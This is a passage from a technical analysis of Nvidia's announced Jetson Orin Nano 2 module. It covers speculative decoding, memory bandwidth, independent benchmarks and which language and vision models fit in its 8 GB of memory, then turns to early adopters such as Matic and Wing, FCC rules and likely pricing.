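Nvidia tested speculative decoding on Thor with Llama 3.3 70B, using 4-bit weights, five proposed tokens per step and one request at a time. Speed rose from 6.27 to 16.19 tokens per second. Nvidia estimates that the weights take up 35 GB, which limits ordinary decoding to 7.8 tokens per second at Thor's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s. The model therefore ran at 80% of that limit without speculative decoding and at about twice the limit with it.

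The gain also depends on what the model writes. In more recent tests, which included newer drafting methods, Nvidia ran Qwen3.8-27B at 27.7 to 34.4 tokens per second, depending on the task (writing or summarizing, for example). A different drafting method worked best for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

Nvidia could easily get a doubling by using speculative decoding only on the Orin Nano 2. The announcement gives no sign that it did, but doesn't rule it out. That comparison would be unfair because the old module can run the same technique. Using it on both would be fair, though the draft and main models would have to fit together in 8 GB.

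### The comparison with an H100

According to Electronic Design, Talla also said that an H100, a large data-center GPU, may generate 30 to 40 tokens per second with a frontier-class model such as Nemotron, while the Orin Nano 2 generates more than 20 with the much smaller Nemotron Nano. Because the two figures are for different models, they don't show that the module is half as fast as an H100.

An H100 has up to 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 28 times as much as the Orin Nano 2. With the 4B Nemotron that Antwon tested, the H100's limit would be nearly 1,200 tokens per second, compared with 42 for the Orin Nano 2.

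The 30 to 40 tokens per second are plausible for a single user and a large model. If a dense model's weights fill all 80 GB of the H100's memory, the limit is about 42 tokens per second. Talla is therefore comparing a model of perhaps 80 GB with one of 3 to 6 GB. Still, a person talking to a robot may not have to wait longer than a person using a chatbot in a data center, since 20 tokens per second is several times faster than people speak. Whether the robot's answers are as good depends on the models, and Talla argues that today's small and medium models are as accurate as the largest ones of a year ago.

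### How much independent tests vary

Owners of the old module have repeated Nvidia's tests with mixed success. In *Jetson Orin Nano Super Dev Kit Performance* (2025), a user called mohamed.alsalti ran Nvidia's benchmark with the same 4-bit MLC models, very short prompts and answers of up to 128 tokens. The first results were closer to the original Orin Nano than to the Super. On the advice of the forum's dusty_nv, who had prepared many of the test models, the user then ran a command that locks the clock speeds at their maximum:

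| Model | Nvidia's result | User's first run | With locked clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 64.5 | 43.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.1 | 27.4 | 39.9 |
| Phi 3.5 | 38.1 | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.0 | 25.1 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.8 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

With the clocks locked, most results come reasonably close to Nvidia's figures, but Qwen2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 were still about a quarter slower. On richer.chan's board, Qwen2.5 7B reached 19.2 tokens per second, so three tests of that model on the same kind of computer differ by up to a third.

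A single command made SmolLM2 and Llama 3.2 3B almost 1.5 times as fast, a larger gain than the table based on the Orin NX predicts for either model on the Orin Nano 2. Comparing a carefully set-up new module with an old one straight out of the box will therefore overstate the difference between them.

Antwon's results are more consistent. Before testing each version of the model, Antwon restarted the software and cleared the memory caches. Antwon then sent a short warm-up request and asked for an answer of up to 256 tokens. Antwon repeated this with three context sizes (the amount of text the software reserves memory for), and the speed changed by no more than 0.5 tokens per second.

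### Energy per token

Neither Antwon nor the two forum users reported power while a language model was running, so their tests give only an upper limit for energy per token. If the old module drew its full 25 watts, the 4B Nemotron used about 1.6 joules per token at Antwon's speed and 1.4 at Nvidia's. A 40% reduction would bring these to about 0.9 and 0.8 joules.

The matrix test in *Performance discrepancy* includes power readings. The module drew 24.4 watts, with 11.7 going to the supply line for the processor and GPU and 5.8 to a second line for other parts of the chip. The user couldn't account for the remaining 6.9 watts, which presumably include power used by the memory chips and lost in voltage conversion.

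The new GPU alone is unlikely to deliver the saving, because cutting 24.4 watts by 40% means saving almost 10 watts, or 83% of what the processor and GPU drew together. Some of the saving has to come from the memory and the rest of the module, and JetsonHacks attributes part of it to the new LPDDR5X memory. Power would be divided differently for a language model, which uses memory more and arithmetic less.

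The claim of equal speed at 15 watts also depends on memory speed. To run Llama 3.1 8B at 19 tokens per second, the new module has to read more than 80 GB/s from memory. The original Orin Nano's memory provided only 68 GB/s at 15 watts, so the new 15-watt mode must run its memory faster. Nvidia hasn't published the memory speed for this mode. Demaitre quotes Talla as promising the "same peak-to-peak performance", but this doesn't make clear whether the module can keep up that speed for hours in a warm case.

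For many robots, power draw between tasks matters more than power draw during them. A log that dusty_nv posted shows an Orin Nano Super drawing 7.2 watts with its GPU idle. Suppose a home robot is on for ten hours a day and runs its language model for ten minutes of that time. It would use about 71 watt-hours while idle and 4 while running the model. Cutting those 4 watt-hours by 40% would save about 2% of the total. Nvidia hasn't said how much power the new module draws when idle.

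### A test that would settle it

Once the module is on sale, anyone with both developer kits could check the claims in a day or two. The tester should run the old module in its 15-watt, 25-watt and uncapped modes, and the new one at 15, 25 and 40 watts, with the same software version, model file and prompts. They should lock the clocks within each mode and discard the first run. They should test both modules with speculative decoding off, then with it on.

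Three tasks would cover most of what matters. Llama 3.1 8B with a short prompt and a long answer tests memory bandwidth, and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B tests a case where the old module leaves some of that bandwidth unused. A vision language model that takes a picture and produces a one-sentence answer tests the tensor cores. For each task, the tester should time prompt processing and answer generation separately and record power at the module's input throughout, including a few minutes of idling. Each run should last at least half an hour so that the module warms up.

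A doubling on the picture task would support Nvidia's account of better tensor cores. Llama 3.1 8B should reach about 27 tokens per second at 40 watts. If it reaches 38 without speculative decoding, something in the setup must be different, because the new module can't read four-bit weights from memory that fast.

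## Which AI models fit in 8 GB of memory

Nvidia's case for the Orin Nano 2 depends on small AI models having become good enough for robots. Talla claims that small and medium models have caught up with last year's largest, and Demaitre reports that he made a bolder version of this claim at the press briefing. Talla said there that the leading models a year earlier had 600 billion to 1 trillion parameters (mostly weights), and that Nvidia could now bring that level of accuracy to the Orin Nano 2.

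Talla puts compact frontier models at 5 to 30 billion parameters, which take up 2.5 to 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. The Orin Nano 2 has 8 GB of memory, too little for the largest of these models, so the claim could be true of them and still not apply to this module.

### Which model sizes the evidence supports

Nvidia concludes that open models from 2026 score about as well as the leading models of 2025 with far fewer parameters. Its evidence is a chart in *Frontier Reasoning Reaches the Edge* that plots models by size, release date and score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, the company that produces the index, gives many models the same tests and combines each model's results into one number.

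That is right for models of around 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares them with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which scored 42 at its medium reasoning setting and 39 at its low one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) adds the smaller versions of Google's Gemma. These are the scores in April 2026, with reasoning switched on:

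| Model | Parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 13.5 GB | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 15.5 GB | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 35 | 17.5 GB | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 27 | 13.5 GB | 31 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 4 GB | 19 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 | 2.6 GB | 15 |

Only the two smallest models in the table would fit on an Orin Nano 2, and both score less than half as much as GPT-5. Gemma 4 E4B has about a thirtieth as many parameters as Qwen3 235B, Alibaba's flagship open model of spring 2025, but nearly matches the original version's score of 20. However, a July 2025 update raised Qwen3 235B's score to 30, so in April 2026 no model in the table supported Talla's claim for a module with 8 GB.

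A model small enough for the Orin Nano 2 may now roughly match GPT-5's low setting. Gemma 4 31B matched that setting on Artificial Analysis's older index. *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, at 263 points on the company's new index, compared with 254 for Gemma 4 31B. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-7B* lists the model at 9 billion stored parameters, which take up 4.5 GB at 4 bits each. It also lists it as a text model, so a robot would need something else to interpret its camera images.

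High scores can also require a lot of reasoning, which takes time. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 with reasoning on and 37 with it off, but it wrote 98 million tokens to complete the tests with reasoning, compared with 25 million without. At 20 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would delay a robot's answer by 50 seconds. A robot that has to reply promptly will mostly have to run its model with reasoning off, which makes its answers somewhat worse.

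Small models also contain less factual knowledge. On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, against −10 for GPT-5. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B did better than the 31B model, at −20, possibly because it declines to answer more often. Poor factual knowledge is a serious weakness in a general assistant, but it matters less in a robot that mostly has to describe what is in front of it.

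### A memory budget for 8 GB

About 7.6 GB of the old module's 8 GB is usable. Without a graphical desktop, the operating system uses 1.1 GB of that, leaving 6.5 GB for the cameras, the AI model and everything else. The figures should be similar on the Orin Nano 2, though Nvidia hasn't published them.

Camera images need little memory. An uncompressed 1080p frame in a common video format is about 3 MB, so keeping ten frames from each of four cameras takes about 125 MB. Most of the space goes to the model's weights and its key-value cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word.

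For each token, every layer of the model stores a "key" and a "value". Both are lists of numbers, divided into groups called heads. The size of the cache is therefore:

**cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens**

Alibaba's Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and usually stores each number in its key-value cache in 2 bytes. The cache therefore takes 147,456 bytes per token, or about 1.2 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words).

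The model has 8.2 billion parameters, which would take up 4.1 GB at exactly 4 bits each. Quantized files are a little larger because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. At an average of 4.5 bits, the weights take up 4.6 GB:

| | Memory |
|---|---|
| Operating system, no desktop | 1.1 GB |
| Qwen3 8B weights | 4.6 GB |
| Key-value cache, 8,192 tokens | 1.2 GB |
| **Total** | **6.9 GB** |
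| Usable on the old module | 7.6 GB |

The model fits, with about 0.7 GB to spare. The margin may be up to half a gigabyte wider, because operating systems usually count memory in units 7% larger than a decimal gigabyte. The software that runs the model also needs working memory, as do the robot's other tasks.

Enerzai, a company that compresses AI models, measured a similar total when it ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on an Orin Nano with llama.cpp. In *Running 8B Llama on Jetson Orin Nano*, the company reports that total memory use peaked at 6.8 GB, leaving little room for other programs.

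A developer can save memory by limiting the length of the conversation. Lowering the limit from 8,192 tokens to 2,048 shrinks Qwen3 8B's cache to 0.3 GB, and storing each cached value in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve that. A conversation of 32,768 tokens would need 4.8 GB for the cache alone, more than the weights take up. Some newer designs avoid much of this growth. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano models, for example, consist largely of Mamba layers, which store a fixed amount of data however long the conversation gets.

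Enerzai went further and compressed the weights to an average of 1.58 bits, roughly what it takes to store one of three values. Peak memory use fell to 4.1 GB. Enerzai doesn't report the compressed model's accuracy, and says it needs more training to follow instructions well.

For anyone who would rather not do the arithmetic, a guide on Nvidia's forum, *AI Models That Run on Jetson Orin Nano Super (8GB)*, gives rough figures. They include whether the model can share the module with speech recognition and a synthetic voice:

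| Model size | Bits per weight | Memory | Room for speech software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 billion | 8 | 2–3 GB | Yes, plenty |
| 3–4 billion | 4 | 3–4 GB | Yes |
| 7–8 billion | 4 | 5–6 GB | Only by moving some data to the drive |

The guide puts the upper limit at about 10 billion parameters for language models and 4 billion for vision language models. The first limit agrees with the budget above, since 10 billion parameters at 4.5 bits take up 5.6 GB, which leaves 0.9 GB for the cache and everything else. A robot that has to listen, talk and move needs a smaller model.

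### Why a 30-billion model doesn't fit

Thirty billion parameters take up 15 GB at 4 bits each, nearly twice the module's memory. Fitting them into the available 6.5 GB would require storing each one in about 1.7 bits, with no room left for the cache.

A mixture-of-experts model such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning also doesn't fit in 8 GB. At 4 bits, it reads only about 1.5 GB of weights per token, but the weights it needs change from token to token, so the computer has to keep all 15 GB in memory. If the model did fit, the new module's 120 GB/s of bandwidth would allow up to 80 tokens per second, compared with 8 for an ordinary model of the same size.

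One could leave most of a model's weights on the drive and fetch them as needed. A fast drive on the new module's four-lane link could deliver about 8 GB/s. Fetching 1.5 GB for each token would take 0.19 seconds, which limits the model to about 5 tokens per second. It would be somewhat faster if the needed weights were already in memory. This speed might be enough for writing a report in the background, but not for a conversation.

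The 16 GB T2000 would have almost no memory left after loading 15 GB of weights. The cheapest Jetson on sale today that can comfortably hold such a model is the 32 GB AGX Orin, at $1,799.

### What Nvidia recommends for the Orin Nano

Nvidia's own advice follows the same division. In September 2026, ten days after announcing the new module, Nvidia recommended Gemma 4 E4B as a starting point for the Orin Nano, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B only for the AGX Orin and AGX Thor. The chart in the same post shows the progress of small models in general, so readers could easily assume, wrongly, that the Orin Nano runs the models at the top.

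The "E4B" in Gemma 4 E4B stands for 4 billion "effective" parameters, but Artificial Analysis counts 8 billion in total, so its 4-bit weights take up 4 to 4.6 GB. The model accepts images, video and sound as well as text, which makes it attractive for a robot.

Elsewhere Nvidia is more cautious. Its page on choosing an embedded platform pairs the 8 GB Orin Nano with Qwen 3.5 2B and a context of 16,384 tokens, and lists Gemma 4 E4B under the Orin NX. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenClaw on Jetson*, a tutorial for a personal assistant that can use other programs, also uses Qwen 3.5 2B for the Orin Nano. Nvidia's *Getting Started with Edge AI on NVIDIA Jetson* describes the module as suitable for models of up to nearly 4 billion parameters, with or without vision.

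These recommendations probably differ because the products differ. Gemma 4 E4B makes sense if the model is the main thing running on the module. If the model has to share memory with camera, mapping and speech software, one with 2 to 4 billion parameters is safer.

### How much memory Cosmos Reason2-2B needs

The software around a model can greatly affect how much memory is needed to run it. AI Productivity reports that the 4-bit version of Cosmos Reason2-2B takes about 5.8 GB on the old module with a context of up to 2,048 tokens, although 2 billion parameters should occupy little more than 1 GB at 4 bits.

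The figure appears neither in the Hugging Face tutorial that the site refers to nor on Embedl's page for the 4-bit version. The tutorial allows a context of only 256 tokens.

The site's speed of 16 to 17 tokens per second is doubtful too, because Embedl lists 42 for images and 56 for text on the same module. Embedl also lists about 17 milliseconds per token for text, so the site may have mistaken milliseconds per token for tokens per second. If Embedl's results are right, the old module already uses its bandwidth much better with this model than it would at the slower speed, so the Orin Nano 2 has less room to double the speed.

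The 5.8 GB may still be a genuine measurement, but it probably reflects the memory vLLM reserves rather than what the model needs. Embedl runs the model with vLLM, which reserves a fixed share of memory at startup and uses the space left after loading the weights for its cache. Embedl's example sets that share to 75%, or 5.7 GB out of 7.6 GB. Nvidia measured 2.2 GB for a 4-bit version of the same model with the leaner llama.cpp.

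The software also determines how many tokens the model can handle at once. A reader who tried the Hugging Face tutorial found that 256 tokens were too few for a picture and recommended at least 1,024, but had no memory left to run ROS alongside the model. Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos Reason2 Models on Jetson* sets the limit at 768 tokens. A single image uses 500 to 600 of them, which leaves 150 to 200 for the answer, or a little over 100 words.

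For the Orin Nano, Jetson AI Lab's *Cosmos Reason 2 2B* recommends llama.cpp instead, with 8-bit weights and a context of 8,192 tokens. This change of software allows a context more than ten times as long on the same module.

### What 4-bit weights gain and what they cost

Because Orin chips have to expand 4-bit weights before multiplying them, the format saves storage and reading time but no arithmetic.

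Embedl's tests on an AGX Orin show the difference clearly. They compare the original 16-bit Cosmos Reason2-2B with the 4-bit version:

| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 46 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Time to first token, text prompt | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Time to first token, 1080p video | 521 ms | 508 ms |

Text generation became 2.2 times as fast, while prompt processing time barely changed. On the Orin Nano Super, the 16-bit original ran out of memory. Nvidia measured it at 6.6 GB, which is slightly too much when the operating system uses 1.1 GB.

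Using 4-bit weights mainly saves memory for a robot that looks at many pictures and gives very short answers. This is true on the old module and presumably on the new one.

The price is some loss of accuracy. Embedl's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B-NVFP4A16* lists scores on nine tests of physical understanding for the original and several compressed versions. Edge2 appears to be a mixed version, which keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. These are four of the tests, with the average of all nine:

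| Test | Original, 16-bit | Plain 4-bit | Edge2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboVQA (questions about robot tasks) | 90.9 | 80.9 | 85.5 |
| RoboFail (failed robot actions) | 49.0 | 42.0 | 54.0 |
| AV (driving) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 45.0 |
| BridgeData V2 (robot arms) | 42.0 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| Average of all nine | 51.9 | 49.5 | 51.5 |

Plain 4-bit weights lowered the average score by 2.4 points, a relative loss of about 5%. That is within the range Kubwimana and Huang found for their reasoning models. But the score fell by 10 points on RoboVQA, the kind of task a robot maker would probably care about most.

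Embedl said in *Cosmos-Reason2-2B on Jetson Orin Nano Super*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, that its mixed-precision version, Edge2, had "virtually the same accuracy" as the original. That is fair for the average, but Edge2 scores 5.5 points lower than the original on RoboVQA.

The individual results are noisy, though. The RoboVQA scores are consistent with a test of only 110 questions, so the 10-point drop would be 11 more wrong answers. Edge2 also beats the original by 5 points on RoboFail, and there is no obvious reason compression would make a model better at recognizing failures.

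Nvidia recommends starting with the most accurate version of a model and lowering the precision step by step until the results are no longer good enough for the product. If the version that fits in memory isn't accurate enough, developers can train the compressed model to imitate the original. Nvidia thinks most applications won't need this, but it warns that general benchmarks can't show whether a compressed model still works on a customer's own data. A company making a cleaning robot, for instance, would have to test the model on pictures of floors.

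### What the model does on a robot

Models of this size can describe a scene, answer questions about it and interpret spoken orders. One of Nvidia's examples is asking a model whether a 3D print on camera is failing. Jetson AI Lab says Cosmos Reason2-2B can spot anomalies and do spatial reasoning, such as working out where objects are relative to each other.

Caterpillar is developing an assistant for its mini-excavators that shows how a robot or vehicle could respond to spoken orders. In a demonstration Su describes, separate speech models handled the operator's voice, while Qwen3 4B interpreted the requests and wrote the replies. The demonstration ran on a Jetson Thor, but at 4 bits the language model would take up only about 2.4 GB, so the same combination of models could work on a much smaller module.

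The model usually runs alongside other programs. In Jetson AI Lab's *Reachy Mini Jetson Assistant*, Cosmos Reason2-2B processes the camera image and generates the reply. Other programs detect when someone is speaking, turn speech into text, read the reply aloud, find faces and move the robot's head.

Speed is a major reason for keeping movement control separate from the language model. In Embedl's tests on the Orin Nano Super, the model started answering about 0.1 seconds after receiving an image but took 5.5 seconds to finish an answer of up to 256 tokens. A robot moving at 1 meter per second would travel 5.5 meters in that time. Su describes a humanoid robot from Nvidia's researchers. Its controller updates 50 times per second, and its motion planner takes about 12 milliseconds per pass on a Jetson Orin. At 20 tokens per second, a language model takes 50 milliseconds to write one token.

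Faster control software therefore still handles balance, steering and stopping before an obstacle. The language model can set the kitchen as the robot's destination, while the navigation software plans the path and avoids the table. This arrangement matches Talla's description of putting language models "on top of the other autonomous capabilities". It is also safer when the control software can reject a wrong answer from the model before the robot acts on it.

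Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, control movement directly. They take camera images and a command like "open the drawer" and output joint positions instead of text. Nvidia's GR00T is one example. Nvidia says these models can run in under 30 milliseconds per step once optimized, fast enough for many movements. Su gives examples of GR00T controlling robots from an onboard Jetson, but the only module Su names in them is Thor, so they don't show that an 8 GB Orin Nano could do the same.

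## The first adopters and the wait for release in 2027

Nvidia names four companies as early users of the Orin Nano 2, but only Matic, which makes home cleaning robots, has said it will put the module in a product. In its press release, Nvidia lists Cognex, Doosan Bobcat and Matic among the first to "adopt and explore" the module, but doesn't say which are adopting it and which are only exploring it. Nvidia also names Wing, a drone company that plans to evaluate the module. The release includes no statement from Cognex or Doosan Bobcat and mentions no product from either company.

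| Company | Machine | Computer it uses now | Commitment to the Orin Nano 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matic | Home cleaning robot | Orin Nano | Will ship it once it is available |
| Wing | Delivery drone | Orin Nano Super | Plans to evaluate it |
| Cognex | Factory cameras | Not stated | Named by Nvidia, no details |
| Doosan Bobcat | Compact loaders and excavators | Not stated | Named by Nvidia, no details |

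Demaitre describes the four as "evaluating or using" the module and counts Matic among the users. Since the module isn't on sale, any use before 2027 has to rely on early samples from Nvidia. The press release ends with a legal notice that its expectations, including those about partners, may not be met.

### Matic's cleaning robot

Matic makes a robot that vacuums and mops floors. The robot navigates with five cameras instead of the laser scanner found in many robot vacuums, and its onboard computer builds a 3D map of the home. In Ma's *Reimagining Home Cleaning with Matic* (2024), the company said only that the robot ran on a Jetson Orin chip. RTINGS' *Matic Robot Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) identifies the computer as an Orin Nano.

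On the day of Nvidia's announcement, Matic's chief executive, Navneet Dalal, wrote that the company's robot "will ship with Jetson Orin Nano 2 as soon as it is available" (Dalal, 2026, *Twice the Intelligence. Still Nothing Leaves Your Home*). His post doesn't mention an upgrade for the more than 13,000 robots already in homes, so the commitment seems to cover new robots only.

Dalal names a consumer price, a battery and heat as the main constraints on a robot that does its own computing. Price is probably the tightest. Gadget Review's *The Matic Robot Vacuum Drives Itself Off a Ramp to Greet You* gives the robot's price as $1,095, rising to $1,245 in December 2025. An 8 GB Orin Nano, at July's list price of $399, costs 32% of that $1,245. The new module would cost 52% if it were priced like the 8 GB Orin NX, at $649. Matic may well pay less than list price, but it can't absorb a few hundred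 dollars per robot as easily as a maker of industrial machines could.

Nvidia has promised twice the speed, not the "twice the intelligence" in the title of Dalal's post, and the memory is still 8 GB. Matic could move to much larger models only if it currently uses the 4 GB Orin Nano. In that case, the extra memory could easily matter more than the extra speed, but RTINGS doesn't specify the version.

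It's also unclear how much a faster computer would improve the cleaning. Vacuum Wars' *Matic Robot Vacuum Review* found that the robot covered 0.52 square meters per minute, compared with an average of 0.75 for robot vacuums. It took 227 minutes to clean a floor plan that others finish in about an hour. Vacuum Wars thought software updates might fix this. RTINGS found that the app showed which spots the robot had missed, but the robot didn't go back to clean them. It also mistook stains for obstacles and drove around them, which RTINGS attributed to software. A faster chip might let Matic run a better model for recognizing stains, but it won't by itself make the robot return to spots it missed.

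The two reviews differ on how well the robot avoids obstacles, the task where the onboard computer should help most. RTINGS rated the robot among the best it had tested. In Vacuum Wars' standard test, it avoided 14 of 24 objects, slightly below the average of 17, though the reviewers thought it did noticeably better in everyday use.

### Who interprets the spoken commands

Conversation is one of Matic's main reasons for wanting the new module. On August 13, 2026, the company launched Cues, a software update that lets owners point at a mess and tell the robot, in any of more than 70 languages, to clean it. Dalal writes that Cues is "processed entirely on the robot".

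Matic's other founder, Mehul Nariyawala, gave a different account. He told the technology writer John Koetsier that the robot itself recognizes the wake phrase and gestures, but uses Google's Gemini, a large AI model that runs in data centers, to interpret the command that follows. Koetsier (2026) reports in *‘Most American’ Robot Doesn’t Yet Pass FCC 65% Made-In-America Rules* that Matic sends these commands anonymously and keeps all camera data on the robot. Owners who don't want their commands sent to Gemini can leave Cues off.

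Matic's *Frequently Asked Questions* also promises that the company never sends customers' data to the cloud for processing. Perhaps the robot converts speech to text and sends only the text. The audio would then stay at home, but Dalal's "entirely" would still be wrong.

Nariyawala said Matic chose Gemini because it handles so many languages and commands. Once the company knows which commands people use most, it plans to train a smaller model that runs on the robot. The Orin Nano 2 could run such a model, but the old module probably could too. Embedl measured 56 tokens per second for Cosmos Reason2-2B on the Orin Nano Super, and at that speed interpreting a command in 30 tokens would take about half a second. Fitting the model into memory next to the mapping software and making it work well in 70 languages are likely to be harder, and a faster chip with 8 GB wouldn't help much with either.

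### What 10 watts does to running time

Dalal also expects a longer running time from the same battery, based on Nvidia's claim that the new module needs 15 watts where the old one needed 25. If a robot draws *P* watts on average, saving 10 watts gives:

**new running time = old running time × P ÷ (P − 10)**

Matic's FAQ lists 2.5 hours of vacuuming or 3 hours of mopping per charge, but doesn't list the battery's capacity. With a 100 watt-hour battery, the robot would draw 40 watts on average while vacuuming, and saving 10 watts would add 50 minutes of vacuuming per charge. With a 200 watt-hour battery, it would draw 80 watts, and the same saving would add about 21 minutes.

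Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a 564 watt-hour battery that typically lasts about 90 minutes, according to the company's *Spot Battery Shipping Guidance*. (Boston Dynamics isn't one of the adopters Nvidia named.) That is an average draw of 376 watts, so saving 10 watts would add about two and a half minutes of runtime. The computer's power draw matters more when a robot moves less. With the motors off, Spot lasts 180 minutes, and the same saving would add about 10 minutes.

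Matic may not save 10 watts. It designed its robot before Nvidia introduced the 25-watt mode, and Nvidia left the slower settings as the default. Unless Matic has switched modes since, its computer already runs at 15 watts or less. In that case, the new module would be faster at the same power but wouldn't extend battery life.

Most owners probably wouldn't notice a longer running time. Dalal reports that the robots clean 3 million square feet per day, or about 230 per robot, and that the average customer runs theirs once a day. Vacuum Wars estimates that one charge covers about 755 square feet. People with large homes would benefit, but faster cleaning would help them more. At the average speed in Vacuum Wars' tests, the robot would cover about 1,090 square feet on the same charge.

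### A new computer and the FCC

Changing the computer could also cause Matic a regulatory problem. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which authorizes wireless devices in the United States, added foreign-produced robots to its list of equipment it considers a national security risk. Koetsier reports that the definition covers most robot vacuums. Models the FCC has already authorized can stay on sale, but new ones are much harder to get authorized unless at least 65% of their value comes from the United States. Matic assembles its robots in California and doesn't yet meet that threshold.

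If the FCC treats a Matic with a new computer as a new model, the module could make the domestic-content threshold harder to reach. The 35% allowance for foreign content would be $436 if measured against the $1,245 retail price, which is probably a generous basis. A foreign-made module at $399 would use up nearly all of it. When the threshold rises to 70% in 2029, the allowance would fall to $374. Nariyawala told Koetsier that Matic had no idea how the FCC's decision would play out.

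### Wing's delivery drones

Wing, an Alphabet subsidiary that delivers packages by drone from local businesses to people's yards, uses the Orin Nano Super and Nvidia's software in its fleet. Wing's head of perception, Dinuka Abeywardena, said the company is exploring the new module as a way to make its drones more responsive and energy-efficient. This is a weaker commitment than Matic's, which is sensible because a drone that flies over houses needs a lot of testing before its maker changes the computer that interprets its camera images.

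Wing is the most likely of the four to get the full 10-watt saving, because it already uses the Super version with its 25-watt mode. But a drone uses most of its energy to stay in the air. If one draws 500 watts in flight and can fly for 20 minutes, saving 10 watts gives it another 24 seconds. The lower heat might help more, since it could allow a smaller, lighter heat sink.

Speed probably matters most to Wing. A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 1 meter while its computer spends 50 milliseconds on an image. Halving the processing time would halve that distance, or let Wing run a larger vision model with no added delay. Nvidia's doubled speed requires the 40-watt mode, which would use another 15 watts and shorten the flight in the same example by about 35 seconds. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for detecting a power line earlier.

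Nvidia advertises a doubling in tokens per second, so Wing will have to measure how much faster its own image models run.

### Cognex and Doosan Bobcat

Cognex makes cameras and software that inspect products on factory lines and read barcodes. It is presumably adopting the module for vision systems, one of the uses Nvidia lists.

The old module is already fast enough for many such jobs. A line that checks ten parts per second with four cameras needs to process 40 images per second, and the module processed 158 per second with ViT-Base. A faster module would allow more cameras, higher resolution, or a model that can describe a defect it wasn't trained to recognize.

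Many industrial factory cameras get their power through the network cable, and the common PoE+ standard delivers at most 25.5 watts to the device. An old module running at 25 watts would leave almost nothing for the image sensor and lights, while the new one at 15 watts would leave about 10 watts. For this kind of camera, Nvidia's 40% power saving is more useful than the doubled speed, since the 40-watt mode exceeds what the cable can supply.

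Doosan Bobcat, a South Korean company, makes small loaders and excavators under the Bobcat brand. It could use the Orin Nano 2 to run an assistant like the one Caterpillar demonstrated for its mini-excavators, or cameras that warn the driver about people nearby. Both have to work on building sites with poor reception, which favors a computer on the machine.

A loader's computer has to survive heat, dust and vibration, and whether it does depends largely on the carrier board and case. Power use and price shouldn't matter much. A draw of 10 watts is negligible next to an engine that produces tens of kilowatts, and a $399 module is about 1% of the price of a $40,000 loader.

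### What the board makers add

Nvidia names 22 partners that supply carrier boards, complete computers, software or ready-made designs for Jetson. They are mostly useful to companies that know what their robot should do but don't want to design a circuit board for it.

Antmicro publishes the design of its Orin carrier board as open hardware, so customers can study and change it. A robot maker might build a prototype with the standard board. Antmicro can then alter the ports, layout and size to fit the product. It has done this for Aethero, whose space computers use custom versions of the board.

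Antmicro also builds a version of Linux for each customer's hardware, with drivers for its parts, and provides tools for testing the finished board. Another of its tools sends updates to devices in the field. Without it, a company with robots at hundreds of customers might have to visit each one to fix a faulty update.

Antmicro lists its current board as compatible with the Orin NX and the Orin Nano, but not yet with the Orin Nano 2. A company that doesn't want to wait could develop on the old module and switch later, as long as it checks the pins, power supply and cooling before ordering boards in quantity.

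### Three million developers, ten thousand companies

Besides the four early adopters, Nvidia cites more than 3 million developers. It says they "have built" on its robotics software and hardware in the summary of its press release, but further down it says they "are building" on it. Only the first wording would cover someone who followed a Jetson tutorial in 2019 and never came back.

The figure also covers more than Jetson. Demaitre explains that Nvidia's robotics products include simulation software and computers for training models, and that Jetson is the part that goes into the robot. In July, Nvidia said Jetson alone had more than 2.5 million developers.

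Talla told reporters that more than 10,000 companies are shipping or developing products based on Jetson, and that thousands of them ship products with the entry-level modules. These figures are better evidence of commercial demand than the count of 3 million developers, though "developing" can mean anything from a prototype to a finished design. If all 3 million developers worked at those 10,000 companies, each company would employ an average of 300, so a large share must be students, hobbyists or people who only tried the software.

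Neither number shows how many modules Nvidia sells. Matic is the only one of the four with a public count, and 13,000 modules at $399 would bring in about $5.2 million. Nvidia will need many customers much larger than Matic, or a great many its size, to recover the cost of a new chip.

### The price, and the wait

Nvidia gave no price in August, and its specification page still did not list the module in early November. The company aims to release both the module and the developer kit in the first half of 2027, four to ten months after the announcement. The original Orin Nano module went on sale about four months after it was announced, and the developer kit after about six.

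The 8 GB Orin Nano costs $399 and the 8 GB Orin NX costs $649, and ServeTheHome places the new module between them. Nvidia plans to keep selling the old Orin Nano, but few customers would choose it over a faster module at the same price unless they needed its 7-watt mode or didn't want to change an existing design. A price close to $399 would also take sales from the Orin NX, while one close to $649 would make the new module hard to recommend to Orin Nano customers. A price around $500 seems most likely, but memory prices could change that before release.

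Whether $500 would be good value depends on the work. If the new module is twice as fast for a given task, it offers more speed per dollar than the old one at any price below $798. For ordinary text generation, a gain of about 1.3 times looks more realistic for most of the models Nvidia has tested, which puts the break-even price at about $519. A company that needs the lower power draw might pay more than either break-even price.

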